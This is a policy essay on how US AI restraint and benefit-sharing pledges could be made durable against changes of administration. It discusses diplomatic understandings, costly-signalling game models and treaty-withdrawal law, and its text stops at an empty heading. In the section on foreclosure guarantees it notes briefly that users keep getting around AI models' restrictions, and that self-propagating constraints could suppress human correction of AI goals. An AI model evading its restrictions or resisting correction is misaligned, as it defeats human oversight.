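# Anchoring US AI restraint and benefit-sharing pledges against changes of administration

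## AI pledges by the United States and how an election can undo them

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are American, and the US government has begun to make pledges about AI to other countries. Some are restraint pledges, which are promises not to build certain AI capabilities or not to use them in certain ways, such as to threaten another state's survival. Others are benefit-sharing pledges, which offer other countries money, computing power, access to AI models or other gains from the technology. A president can make either kind without asking Congress, and recent presidents have mostly done so. The next president can then drop the pledge, sometimes on the first day in office.

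A government that gives up its own AI programme in exchange for a US promise bears the risk that a later administration will break it, because that government will already have done its part by the time an American election comes round. The traditional safeguard is a treaty, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and few presidents can get those for anything contested. The remaining options are lesser devices: laws that forbid a president to leave an arrangement, money paid in advance, endowments, jointly owned computing centres, company charters, coalitions of US states, and private donors. Few of these have yet been used to secure an AI pledge, so most of the evidence on how durable they are comes from alliances, climate finance, shared science facilities and public health.

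### Promises of restraint

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, considers Biden's dealings with Xi perhaps the most significant part of his AI diplomacy, and counts that diplomacy among the efforts that "seem to have fizzled" or lost priority under Donald Trump. The two leaders' statement did not provide for inspections or penalties or say how long it would last, so a successor who disliked it had nothing to withdraw from and could just stop mentioning it.

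Trump has since made a similar promise. A first round of talks with Xi on AI, in Beijing in May 2026, ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held a dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

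Accounts of what they agreed there differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance used a different phrase in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account in a television interview the next day, covered in a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then spoke only of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version of the pledge but might not break the second.

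No published text settles which one the presidents meant. None of the written statements released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), and neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the region's leaders that the United States opposed global AI rules, EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A later president could honour the Shenzhen understanding, narrow it or deny that it ever existed without contradicting any document.

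Companies have also started to propose restraint. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. They want AI laboratories to agree on the limits together and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI is making this proposal to its rivals, and no government is a party to it. It is relevant to the diplomatic pledges because a president could adopt such a limit and offer it to other countries, and because a firm that had bound itself might keep to the limit after the government lost interest.

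### Promises to share

The best documented benefit-sharing pledge is the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched in New York on 23 September 2024 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partners jointly committed more than $100 million to provide computing credits, AI tools, training and local datasets for developing countries, according to *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (U.S. Department of State, 2024). Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits, Anthropic up to $1 million in access to its Claude models, and OpenAI an initial $1 million in credits for its own models.

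The government's share was smaller and less firmly committed. The department said it "intends to provide" $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds", and planned another $23 million "working with Congress". Such wording is normal, since a department cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. It also meant that the announcement gave no foreign ministry or university a claim to any of the money.

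A flyer for the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI invited expressions of interest by 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump's inauguration. A year later, Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, first said the partnership had an "unclear status" and then called it "inoperational". By then the administration had shut down USAID, the foreign aid agency that ran much of the government's digital development work. In July 2025 it had also dismissed diplomats and experts from the State Department's cyber and digital bureau, which split the bureau apart. AI Connect, a related State Department programme, had held no events since November 2024.

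Hollowing out a commitment means ending it in practice, by withholding staff, money or cooperation, without formally leaving it. This is easier for a president than open repudiation because opponents have no single decision to attack. A president can also do this by changing an institution's job. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangers. The following year, Kraus notes, the new administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. Partners in the network still had an American counterpart, but its purpose had changed.

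The Trump administration makes benefit-sharing pledges too. At a summit in June 2026 it launched initiatives under Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains with more than 20 supporting countries, and committed $50 million in foreign assistance, as IANS (2026) reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*. At the same summit Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework for governing AI and urged governments to see the technology through "the lens of opportunity", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had just signed up, and like the countries that answered Blinken's flyer, they may find that the next administration, of either party, prefers its own programme.

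### What a country can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out the standard classification of benefit sharing. It defines benefit sharing as any effort to help other countries obtain the economic and social gains from AI, or obtain them sooner, and sorts the options by the stage of production at which the sharing happens.

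The first stage consists of the resources that go into building AI: computing power (compute), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. States could pool compute and grant access to it, much as European states pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidise chips and cloud services for developers in poorer countries. The next stage is access to finished systems. A user can reach a model through an application, through a programming interface (API) that sends each request to the developer's servers, or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and running it independently. The last stage is the financial proceeds, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue, which could reach other countries as cash transfers, as equity in AI companies or through a global development fund.

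Dennis and colleagues examine which options suit which purpose. If elections are the concern, it also matters how easily the giver can take each option back, and this varies within each of the three stages. Chips are hard to repossess once they have been delivered abroad, while cloud credits can stop overnight. The GovAI paper lists the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed among the advantages of cloud compute. A provider can also shut off an API, but nobody can recall model weights that others have downloaded. Money already paid is gone, but future shares of the profits depend on the government in office at the time.

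Other countries worry that the United States could cut off their access to American AI. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration briefly blocked access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds, as The News International reported in *Marco Rubio pushes back on US tech 'kill switch' concerns* (2026). The foreign reaction was strong enough that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats worldwide talking points to rebut claims of an American "kill switch", a campaign also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. US terms for chip exports have been just as unstable. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put most developing countries under quotas for advanced chips, and Okolo writes that the Trump administration rescinded it in May. The reversal was mostly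 good news for those countries, but it also showed them that American terms can change quickly.

No drafting can remove the conflict between making shared AI safe and making the pledge to share it durable. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to powerful models and to the means of making them could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The natural precaution is to share in a form the giver can monitor and cut off, but a hostile successor can end that form of sharing most easily, and it leaves the recipient most exposed to pressure in the meantime. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" of this kind may amount to dependency. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, go further and argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, in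 which case a gift the giver can revoke at will falls short of what the giver owes. For the most dangerous systems, the precaution probably has to take priority. The case for keeping the power to cut off support is much weaker for money, training, older models and ordinary computing capacity, and pledges of those things have the best chance of becoming hard to reverse.

### The legal forms of a promise

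How easily a president can abandon a pledge depends first on its legal form. Seven forms matter in American practice. Two of them, the congressional-executive agreement and the sole executive agreement, are executive agreements, which are international agreements the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs.

| Form | How it comes about | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president ratifies it after two-thirds of the Senate consent | In practice the president, by giving notice under its terms, though lawyers dispute the power to do so alone |
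| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses of Congress approve it | The president can probably end the international commitment; only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out |
| Sole executive agreement | The president makes it on the president's own constitutional authority | Any later president |
| Non-binding statement | Leaders or officials announce it | Any later president, without notice |
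| Executive order | The president directs federal agencies | Any later president, with a signature |
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Congress, by passing another law |
| Contract | A federal agency signs it with a company or other partner | The agency, usually at the price of compensation |

Most of the AI pledges so far fall in the weaker rows. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings are non-binding statements, and the Partnership for Global Inclusivity consisted of statements of intent and a memorandum of understanding. The nearest thing to a treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States signed in September 2024. A state is not obliged to carry out a convention until it ratifies it, and the United States had not ratified this one when Biden left office.

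Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case of reversal. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Two days later, in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, the White House presented it to foreign governments in London as the "historic" foundation of American policy. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed the State Department and USAID to write a research agenda and a development playbook for AI abroad, both of which Blinken released on the day he launched the Partnership.

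Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. It had been in force for less than fifteen months. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. Nobody could have sued to keep the order, since Biden had included the usual clause saying that it created no rights enforceable in court. Okolo reports that the research agenda is now non-operational.

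### Measuring resistance

An administration with other priorities may leave an inconvenient pledge alone if ending it takes work. A pledge is harder to protect from a determined administration, one that wants to end it and will accept political damage and litigation to do so. Three levels of opposition cover most of the variation in how strong such an administration is.

At the first level, a president acts alone and can undo some of the pledges in the table, as happened with Executive Order 14110. At the second level, majorities in Congress back the president. A statute that survives the first level can fail at this one, although most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Cutting off a programme's money is often easier than repealing the law behind it. At the third level, the president also defies the courts or outlasts them. Outlasting them is the more ordinary danger because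 a lawsuit can take years, and a judge who finally orders a programme restored cannot bring back staff who found other jobs or a foreign partner who signed with someone else.

Four questions show where a given device is weak: how an administration can legally undo it, who can enforce it and in which court, how long undoing it takes, and whether officials can make it ineffective while leaving it formally in place. The Partnership for Global Inclusivity had little protection. Ending it required no legal step, no recipient could sue over a stated intention, and the presidency changed hands before the application deadline.

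Some devices that do well on the first three questions fail the last. Dennis and colleagues observe that the ingredients of AI depend on one another, so a large supply of chips may be worth little to a country without people who can use them. A later administration could fully comply with a statutory duty to provide computing power, yet defeat its purpose by refusing visas to the engineers who were coming to train on it.

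## What makes a promise survive a change of leader

A commitment is a pledge to do something in the future or to refrain from it, and it is credible if the other side believes the promiser will keep it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this definition to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry about preventive war because a rival that expects American AI to leave it defenceless later may attack while it still can.

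Game theorists apply a stricter test, under which a rational rival believes a promise only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. A president's pledge can be sincere and still fail this test, because someone else may hold the office by then.

### Five ways to back a promise

Four of the five mechanisms that Patell and Guest discuss come from the political scientist Kai Quek. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek extended James Fearon's work and sorted the costs a state can accept according to when the state incurs them and whether they depend on its later actions.

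| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the outset | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid in the future | Installment costs | Tied hands |

A state ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. It usually does this by making the promise in public, so that a leader who reneges loses standing with voters and other governments. Political scientists call this penalty audience costs. A state can also show commitment through sunk costs, which it pays at the start, and installment costs, which it pays over time. If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country to show that it will defend that country, the construction bill is a sunk cost and the yearly bill for running the base is an installment cost.

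A state incurs reducible costs at the outset but can earn them back. Quek's examples concern threats. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but loses fewer people if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint. In their version, the United States would place assets in escrow with a third party and recover them only by keeping its word. The assets could be money, or AI chips housed in a country where the United States has little control.

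The fifth mechanism, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, removes the option of breaking the promise. The United States might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive new weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. Developers cannot yet build such systems reliably, since users keep finding ways to get around models' restrictions. A rival would also have to be convinced that the United States had no secret system without these limits, and that a compliant system would not help build a successor without them.

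### Why spending money proves little

Patell and Guest test these mechanisms in a simple game. State A is about to acquire AI that would let it dominate State B, and B must decide whether to attack first. B cannot tell whether A is restrained and would gain nothing from dominating it, or aggressive and would gain *V*. Each side would lose *c* in a war, and A can try to reassure B by accepting a loss of *m*.

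Suppose *m* is a sunk cost. A restrained A that pays it and avoids war ends up with −*m*, so it will pay only if *m* is less than *c*. An aggressive A that pays it, avoids war and then dominates B ends up with *V* − *m*, so it will pay anything up to *V* + *c*. An aggressive government would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, and B learns nothing from seeing A pay. The payment also doesn't restrain A afterwards. Once the AI arrives, an aggressive A gets *V* − *m* if it dominates B and only −*m* if it doesn't. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because A owes them whether or not it attacks.

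Tied hands change A's choice because A loses *m* only if it breaks the promise. An aggressive A gets *V* − *m* by breaking it and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if **the loss from breaking it is at least as large as the gain** (*m* ≥ *V*). When that condition holds, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so B doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Reducible costs work under the same condition, with the forfeited deposit as *m*.

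The two kinds of government behave differently only if an aggressive A would rather fight now than leave its future advantage unused, and the penalty for reneging is at least *V* + *c*. In that case, an aggressive A will refuse to make the promise, and its refusal reveals that it is aggressive.

A president's spending on a promise does little to bind the next president, who responds to the losses that breaking it would bring. Benefit-sharing pledges are a partial exception, because money already delivered is the benefit itself, and the recipient can use it whatever it thinks of the next president. Promises of yearly payments, such as aid that depends on annual appropriations, are much weaker. Quek notes that a state may stop paying some kinds of installment, and that such installments may need tied hands behind them.

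Real audiences may be easier to convince than State B. In December 2017 Quek had 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. The threat came with one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds made the threat more believable when the cost was 10, and reducible costs did so even at 2. This is mildly encouraging for escrow, but the participants were members of the public judging a threat. A foreign ministry judging a promise of restraint has more reason to suspect that an aggressive government would pay to look harmless.

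### Elections and growing power

The game assumes that A stays the same kind of government throughout. That assumption fails if the promiser's intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In the United States, elections make such a change possible on a fixed schedule.

To include this in the game, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained government turns aggressive with probability *p* before the AI arrives, and then breaks its promise. If B would lose *V*<sub>B</sub> by being dominated, it loses *pV*<sub>B</sub> on average by waiting and *c* by fighting, so it holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. In an invented example, if B considers domination five times as bad as war, it will tolerate at most a 20% chance that the government turns aggressive. A single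 close election could raise the chance above 20% in B's eyes, if B believed that one candidate would break the promise and dominate it.

The power shift problem is that the size of the prize, *V*, grows as AI makes the United States stronger, so a penalty that looks severe today may become trivial. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country may not care much about those. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the country gained by it. Patell and Guest suggest that deposits in escrow could rise with the size of the economy, though they doubt that any politically feasible sum would deter a government that expected to dominate the world.

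Restraint pledges face both problems. For most benefit-sharing pledges, type shift matters more, because cancelling a $10 million training programme saves so little that a modest penalty should outweigh the saving. But a determined administration may value the cancellation for its own sake, and by definition it has already accepted the political damage and litigation that make up most ordinary penalties.

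Weaker assurances may be enough to prevent a war if the rival is unsure whether AI could ever give the United States such dominance, or whether Washington would use it. Patell and Guest consider this the realistic case. An assurance may also only need to last until the rival catches up, so it matters how many elections a pledge can survive.

### Surviving three elections

The risk to a bare pledge accumulates quickly over successive elections. Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election has a 0.5 chance of producing a government friendly to the pledge, and that any hostile government ends it. The pledge then has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of surviving three elections, or about twelve years.

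A device that holds in 60% of hostile terms raises the pledge's chance of surviving each election to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. Its chance of surviving all three is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which is roughly four times the chance without the device but still barely better than even. To reach 90% over three elections, the device would have to hold in about 93% of hostile terms.

This multiplication assumes that the result of one election does not affect the next, and that a device that held against one hostile government is neither more nor less likely to hold against another. Neither assumption is quite true. If the parties strictly alternated, a bare pledge could never survive three elections, and one with the device would survive 48% of the time. Courts may also rule the same way on a device every time. If there is a 60% chance that they will always uphold it and a 40% chance that they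 never will, the chance of survival rises to 65%, because a device that is upheld once will be upheld again.

Combining two devices helps less than it appears to, because a president with majorities in Congress can often remove both with the same bill. If two devices each held in 60% of hostile terms and failed independently, at least one would hold in 84% of those terms, and survival over three elections would rise to about 78%.

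### How often new leaders break old promises

Historically, democracies have kept their promises more reliably than the coin-toss example suggests. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They checked whether countries ended alliances before their scheduled date after a new leader came to power with support from different domestic groups than the previous one. Such changes were associated with early endings in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies.

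Leaders may hesitate to break alliances because these are formal agreements. But *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) found a similar pattern in votes at the UN General Assembly, which a new leader can change at once without breaking any agreement. A change in the leader's base of support shifted a country's votes, especially in nondemocracies. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the comparison to four areas of policy and found an exception in trade, where democracies also tended to change course when a leader with a different coalition took over. That exception matters for AI because pledges about chip exports and access to American models are partly trade policy.

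Military operations abroad are a less reassuring precedent. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago's *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (2015) examined every multinational military operation in that period and found that a change of leader made a country more likely to leave early. They argue that new leaders have different preferences, are less attached to the original decision when they weigh evidence about the operation, and owe less to the groups that wanted it. Spain's new prime minister brought home 1,300 soldiers from Iraq within two months of winning the 2004 election, as he had promised voters. François Hollande withdrew French combat troops from Afghanistan about two years ahead of plan after winning in 2012.

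AI pledges probably have more in common with these deployments than with alliances. A leader makes them by executive decision, few domestic groups depend on them, and an opponent can campaign against them. The averages for democracies may also be a poor guide to the present-day United States. Most of this evidence stops in 2001. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds said that Brexit and Donald Trump's first-term changes "may be exceptions" but that political polarisation could alter the pattern.

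### Whether a government should bind its successors

If an AI pledge survives the election of a president who campaigned against it, the voters who elected that president have some reason to feel cheated. Their complaint is strongest when the earlier president made the promise alone, because one person's decision then outlasts both that person's mandate and the next election.

In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". Even if Congress writes into a law that nobody may ever repeal it, the next Congress can repeal it by the ordinary procedure. Lawyers call an attempt to prevent such a repeal "legislative entrenchment". The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that the rule against entrenchment has no sound constitutional basis, but courts have not adopted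 their view.

Marshall also recognised a limit on what a new legislature can do. Georgia had sold a vast tract of land through a corrupt bargain, and the next legislature tried to cancel the sale. The Supreme Court ruled for a later buyer, partly because the state had already made a contract and the land had changed hands.

Contracts are a partial exception to the rule for the federal government too. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count the resulting paper losses as capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and several of the institutions then fell short of their capital requirements. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress had been free to change the law,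 but as Justice David Souter read the contracts in his lead opinion, the government had promised to bear the cost if it did.

*Winstar* is a legal version of tied hands, in which the government must pay damages if it reneges. A contract to supply a foreign university with computing power could work the same way, though many federal contracts let the government terminate for its own convenience and pay much less than full damages. Restraint pledges fit the model badly because courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms, and because the harm from a broken promise of military restraint is hard to value in money. Federal law also bars the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government, from hearing claims that grow out of a treaty.

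Defenders of binding devices can reply that democracies routinely bind future governments, for example by borrowing money or ratifying treaties. Most of the devices also leave a way out. A law that requires Congress to approve withdrawal from an agreement moves the decision from one elected branch to another, and a contract lets a government leave if it pays. Later governments also benefit, because a country that cannot bind itself will get less in return for its promises. Patell and Guest similarly defend restraint as self-interest, arguing that the United States would accept limits to avoid a war that would be terrible for it even if it won.

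These replies are weakest for foreclosure guarantees, and the main warning comes from Patell and Guest themselves. A technique that made each generation of AI systems pass on respect for other states' sovereignty to the next could also lock in "poorly chosen or malicious principles". It would also suppress people's ability to correct an AI system's goals, which many researchers regard as a basic safety requirement. And a country known to be able to bind itself may face pressure to accept unreasonable demands. For restraint pledges, a fixed term with a public renewal procedure would answer much of the democratic objection, and it may weaken security only slightly if the rival needs reassurance only until it catches up.

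## How presidents end treaties and executive agreements without Congress

The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before a president can ratify a treaty, but it has no rule for leaving one. For most of the past century, presidents have ended treaties by notifying the other parties, usually without a vote in either house of Congress. Even if the Senate approved a treaty on AI, a later president could end it alone.

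The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the closest precedent for a restraint pledge in this form. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles, and the Senate consented by 88 votes to 2. The treaty lasted through five changes of president before George W. Bush took office. In December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal without asking Congress, and the treaty ended the following June.

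### From shared power to presidential practice

The United States first ended a treaty in 1798, when it was on the brink of war with France. Congress passed and John Adams signed a law declaring that four French treaties no longer bound the country. Thomas Jefferson concluded that only an act of Congress could end a treaty. But Congress has never again tried to end one directly, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), many commentators regard the episode as an anomaly. Adams apparently never sent France a notice, and French negotiators later argued that the law had not released the United States from its international obligations.

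For the rest of the 19th century, presidents and Congress generally shared the power to end treaties. In 1846 Congress granted James Polk's request for authority to end a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory. In 1855 the Senate alone authorised Franklin Pierce to end a navigation treaty with Denmark. Sometimes Congress gave its approval afterwards. When Confederates raided the North from Canada in 1864, Abraham Lincoln gave Britain notice that he was ending an agreement limiting arms on the Great Lakes. Congress ratified his decision some months later, but Lincoln then withdrew the notice before it took effect.

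In 1899, William McKinley broke with earlier practice by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority. The executive branch was still unsure of this authority, and a 1909 memorandum called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral exits became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and later became the norm for presidents of both parties. In October 2018 alone, the Trump administration announced that it would leave four agreements, including the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range missiles (*Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements*, 2019).

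Some lawyers think this history proves less than presidents claim. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting at which scholars, litigators and former government lawyers urged courts to look only at contested exits, since a termination that nobody opposed is weak evidence of whether a president may act over objections. One participant described research on a State Department list of unilateral terminations that defenders of presidential power often cite. Most entries were old naturalisation agreements that Supreme Court rulings had already made unenforceable, and the executive branch had consulted the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before ending them. These findings weaken the list as a precedent, but they are less help to a foreign government trying to predict what a president will do, because no court ruling has ever kept the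 United States in a treaty that a president wanted to leave.

### Goldwater v. Carter

Only one case on whether a president can end a treaty without Congress has reached the Supreme Court. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and end the 1954 mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the year's notice that the treaty required. Earlier that year Congress had passed a law that asked the president to consult it before any change affecting the treaty, but did not forbid such a change. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

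A district judge ruled that Carter needed legislative approval. The appeals court reversed on 30 November 1979. Two weeks later, without hearing oral argument, the Supreme Court set aside that decision and ordered the case dismissed.

Six justices favoured dismissal but did not agree on why. William Rehnquist and three others considered the dispute a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to settle, because the Constitution gives judges no standard for deciding how a treaty should end. Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress had taken no formal step to oppose Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result without giving reasons. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted full argument. Only William Brennan reached the merits, and he would have upheld Carter on the narrow ground that presidents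 have the power to recognise foreign governments.

*Goldwater v. Carter* therefore did not establish that presidents may withdraw from treaties without Congress. It also left open what happens when a statute forbids withdrawal, a dispute that courts could decide under Powell's reasoning. In practice the dismissal has favoured presidents, because lower courts have relied on Rehnquist's reasoning to reject later suits. When members of the House challenged Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002, partly on Rehnquist's reasoning and partly because the members lacked standing, which requires a concrete personal injury that a court can remedy.

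### The case for presidential power when Congress is silent

Most scholars of foreign relations law accept that a president may leave a treaty if international law permits it and Congress has not prohibited it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding but courts and Congress need not follow, has defended this position at length. Its opinion *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) argues that a withdrawal clause is part of the treaty, so a president who invokes it is carrying out what the Senate approved. It also compares treaties to appointments, since the Senate must confirm many senior officials but the president can dismiss them without its consent.

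Opponents of letting presidents end treaties alone argue that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, part of the "supreme Law of the Land", and that no president can repeal a statute. Defenders of the power reply that this clause only places federal law above state law. They add that Congress can enact a statute over a president's veto, but nobody can make a treaty without the president.

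OLC's comparison with appointments is its weaker argument, because a treaty partner, unlike a dismissed official, never worked for the president. Its argument from the withdrawal clause is stronger, because the Senate has known for decades how presidents read these clauses and has kept approving treaties that contain them. If Congress had been silent, a court that reached the merits would probably side with the president, and the same would apply to an AI treaty with an ordinary withdrawal clause.

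### Open Skies and the claim of exclusive power

In 2020 the executive branch went further and claimed that Congress may not restrict treaty withdrawal even by statute. The dispute concerned the Open Skies Treaty, which let its 34 members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice of withdrawal. On 22 May 2020 the secretaries of state and defence told Congress that Trump had decided to leave and would not wait the 120 days. The United States left that November, when the treaty's six-month notice period ended.

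If the administration had waited the 120 days required by law, it could not have given notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty until 19 September 2020, and the exit would have taken effect around 19 March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's term. Biden could have cancelled the notice before then, as Lincoln did in 1865 and as Barack Obama did after starting to leave a Pacific tuna treaty in 2016. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* reports that Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed that the remaining members stop the clock one minute before the deadline to give Biden that chance, but nothing came of it.

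The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved skipping the notice period in advance, in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It argued that leaving a treaty is an act of diplomacy and that only the president speaks for the country abroad. It relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports, because the president alone decides which governments to recognise. OLC conceded that Congress had often taken part in ending treaties, but found no case in which it had kept one in force against a president's wishes. OLC released the opinion, together with the NAFTA one, only in December 2020 (Klehm, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations*, 2020), after the withdrawal was complete.

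The main objection rests on the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which courts use for conflicts between the president and Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden the action. In that last case, the president wins only by showing that the Constitution gives Congress no say. The Supreme Court appears to have upheld a president's defiance of a foreign policy statute only once, in *Zivotofsky*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. Participants in the Brookings meeting called OLC's position untenable and urged a future administration to withdraw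 the opinion.

They are probably right about the law. But Congress took no formal action after the exit from Open Skies, and OLC's opinion still stands, so officials will follow it until a court overrules it or a later administration withdraws it. Congress has since challenged OLC's view with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave NATO without legislative approval.

A delay is easier to defend if the parties write it into the agreement, because under OLC's own theory the president carries out the agreement's terms. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice for three years and then required a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. An AI agreement with a notice period longer than four years would always give voters a chance to choose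 a president who might cancel the exit. It would not prevent a president from ending compliance before the exit took effect. Trump also said in his 2017 announcement that the United States would stop implementing the Paris agreement that same day.

### The mirror principle

Under the mirror principle, leaving an agreement requires the same approval as entering it. For a treaty, that means at least the Senate's consent. The principle is intuitively appealing, and the Brookings participants found support for it abroad in a 2017 UK Supreme Court ruling that ministers needed Parliament's approval before beginning the formal process of leaving the European Union. Supporters also argue that a president's need to act fast, the usual argument for unilateral exit, matters little when nothing is urgent. They add that a country whose presidents undo one another's commitments will find it harder to obtain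 commitments from others.

American practice since 1899 has gone against the principle, and one participant expected the Supreme Court to reject a version based on the Constitution's original meaning. Under the strict form, leaving a treaty would require two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could keep the country in it against the wishes of the president and majorities in both houses. A softer form, which requires only an ordinary act of Congress, avoids this problem.

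Even if courts adopted the mirror principle, it would not protect the AI pledges that presidents have made so far. Presidents entered into the Lima and Shenzhen understandings without congressional approval, so the principle would let a successor leave them the same way.

### Agreements that never went to the Senate

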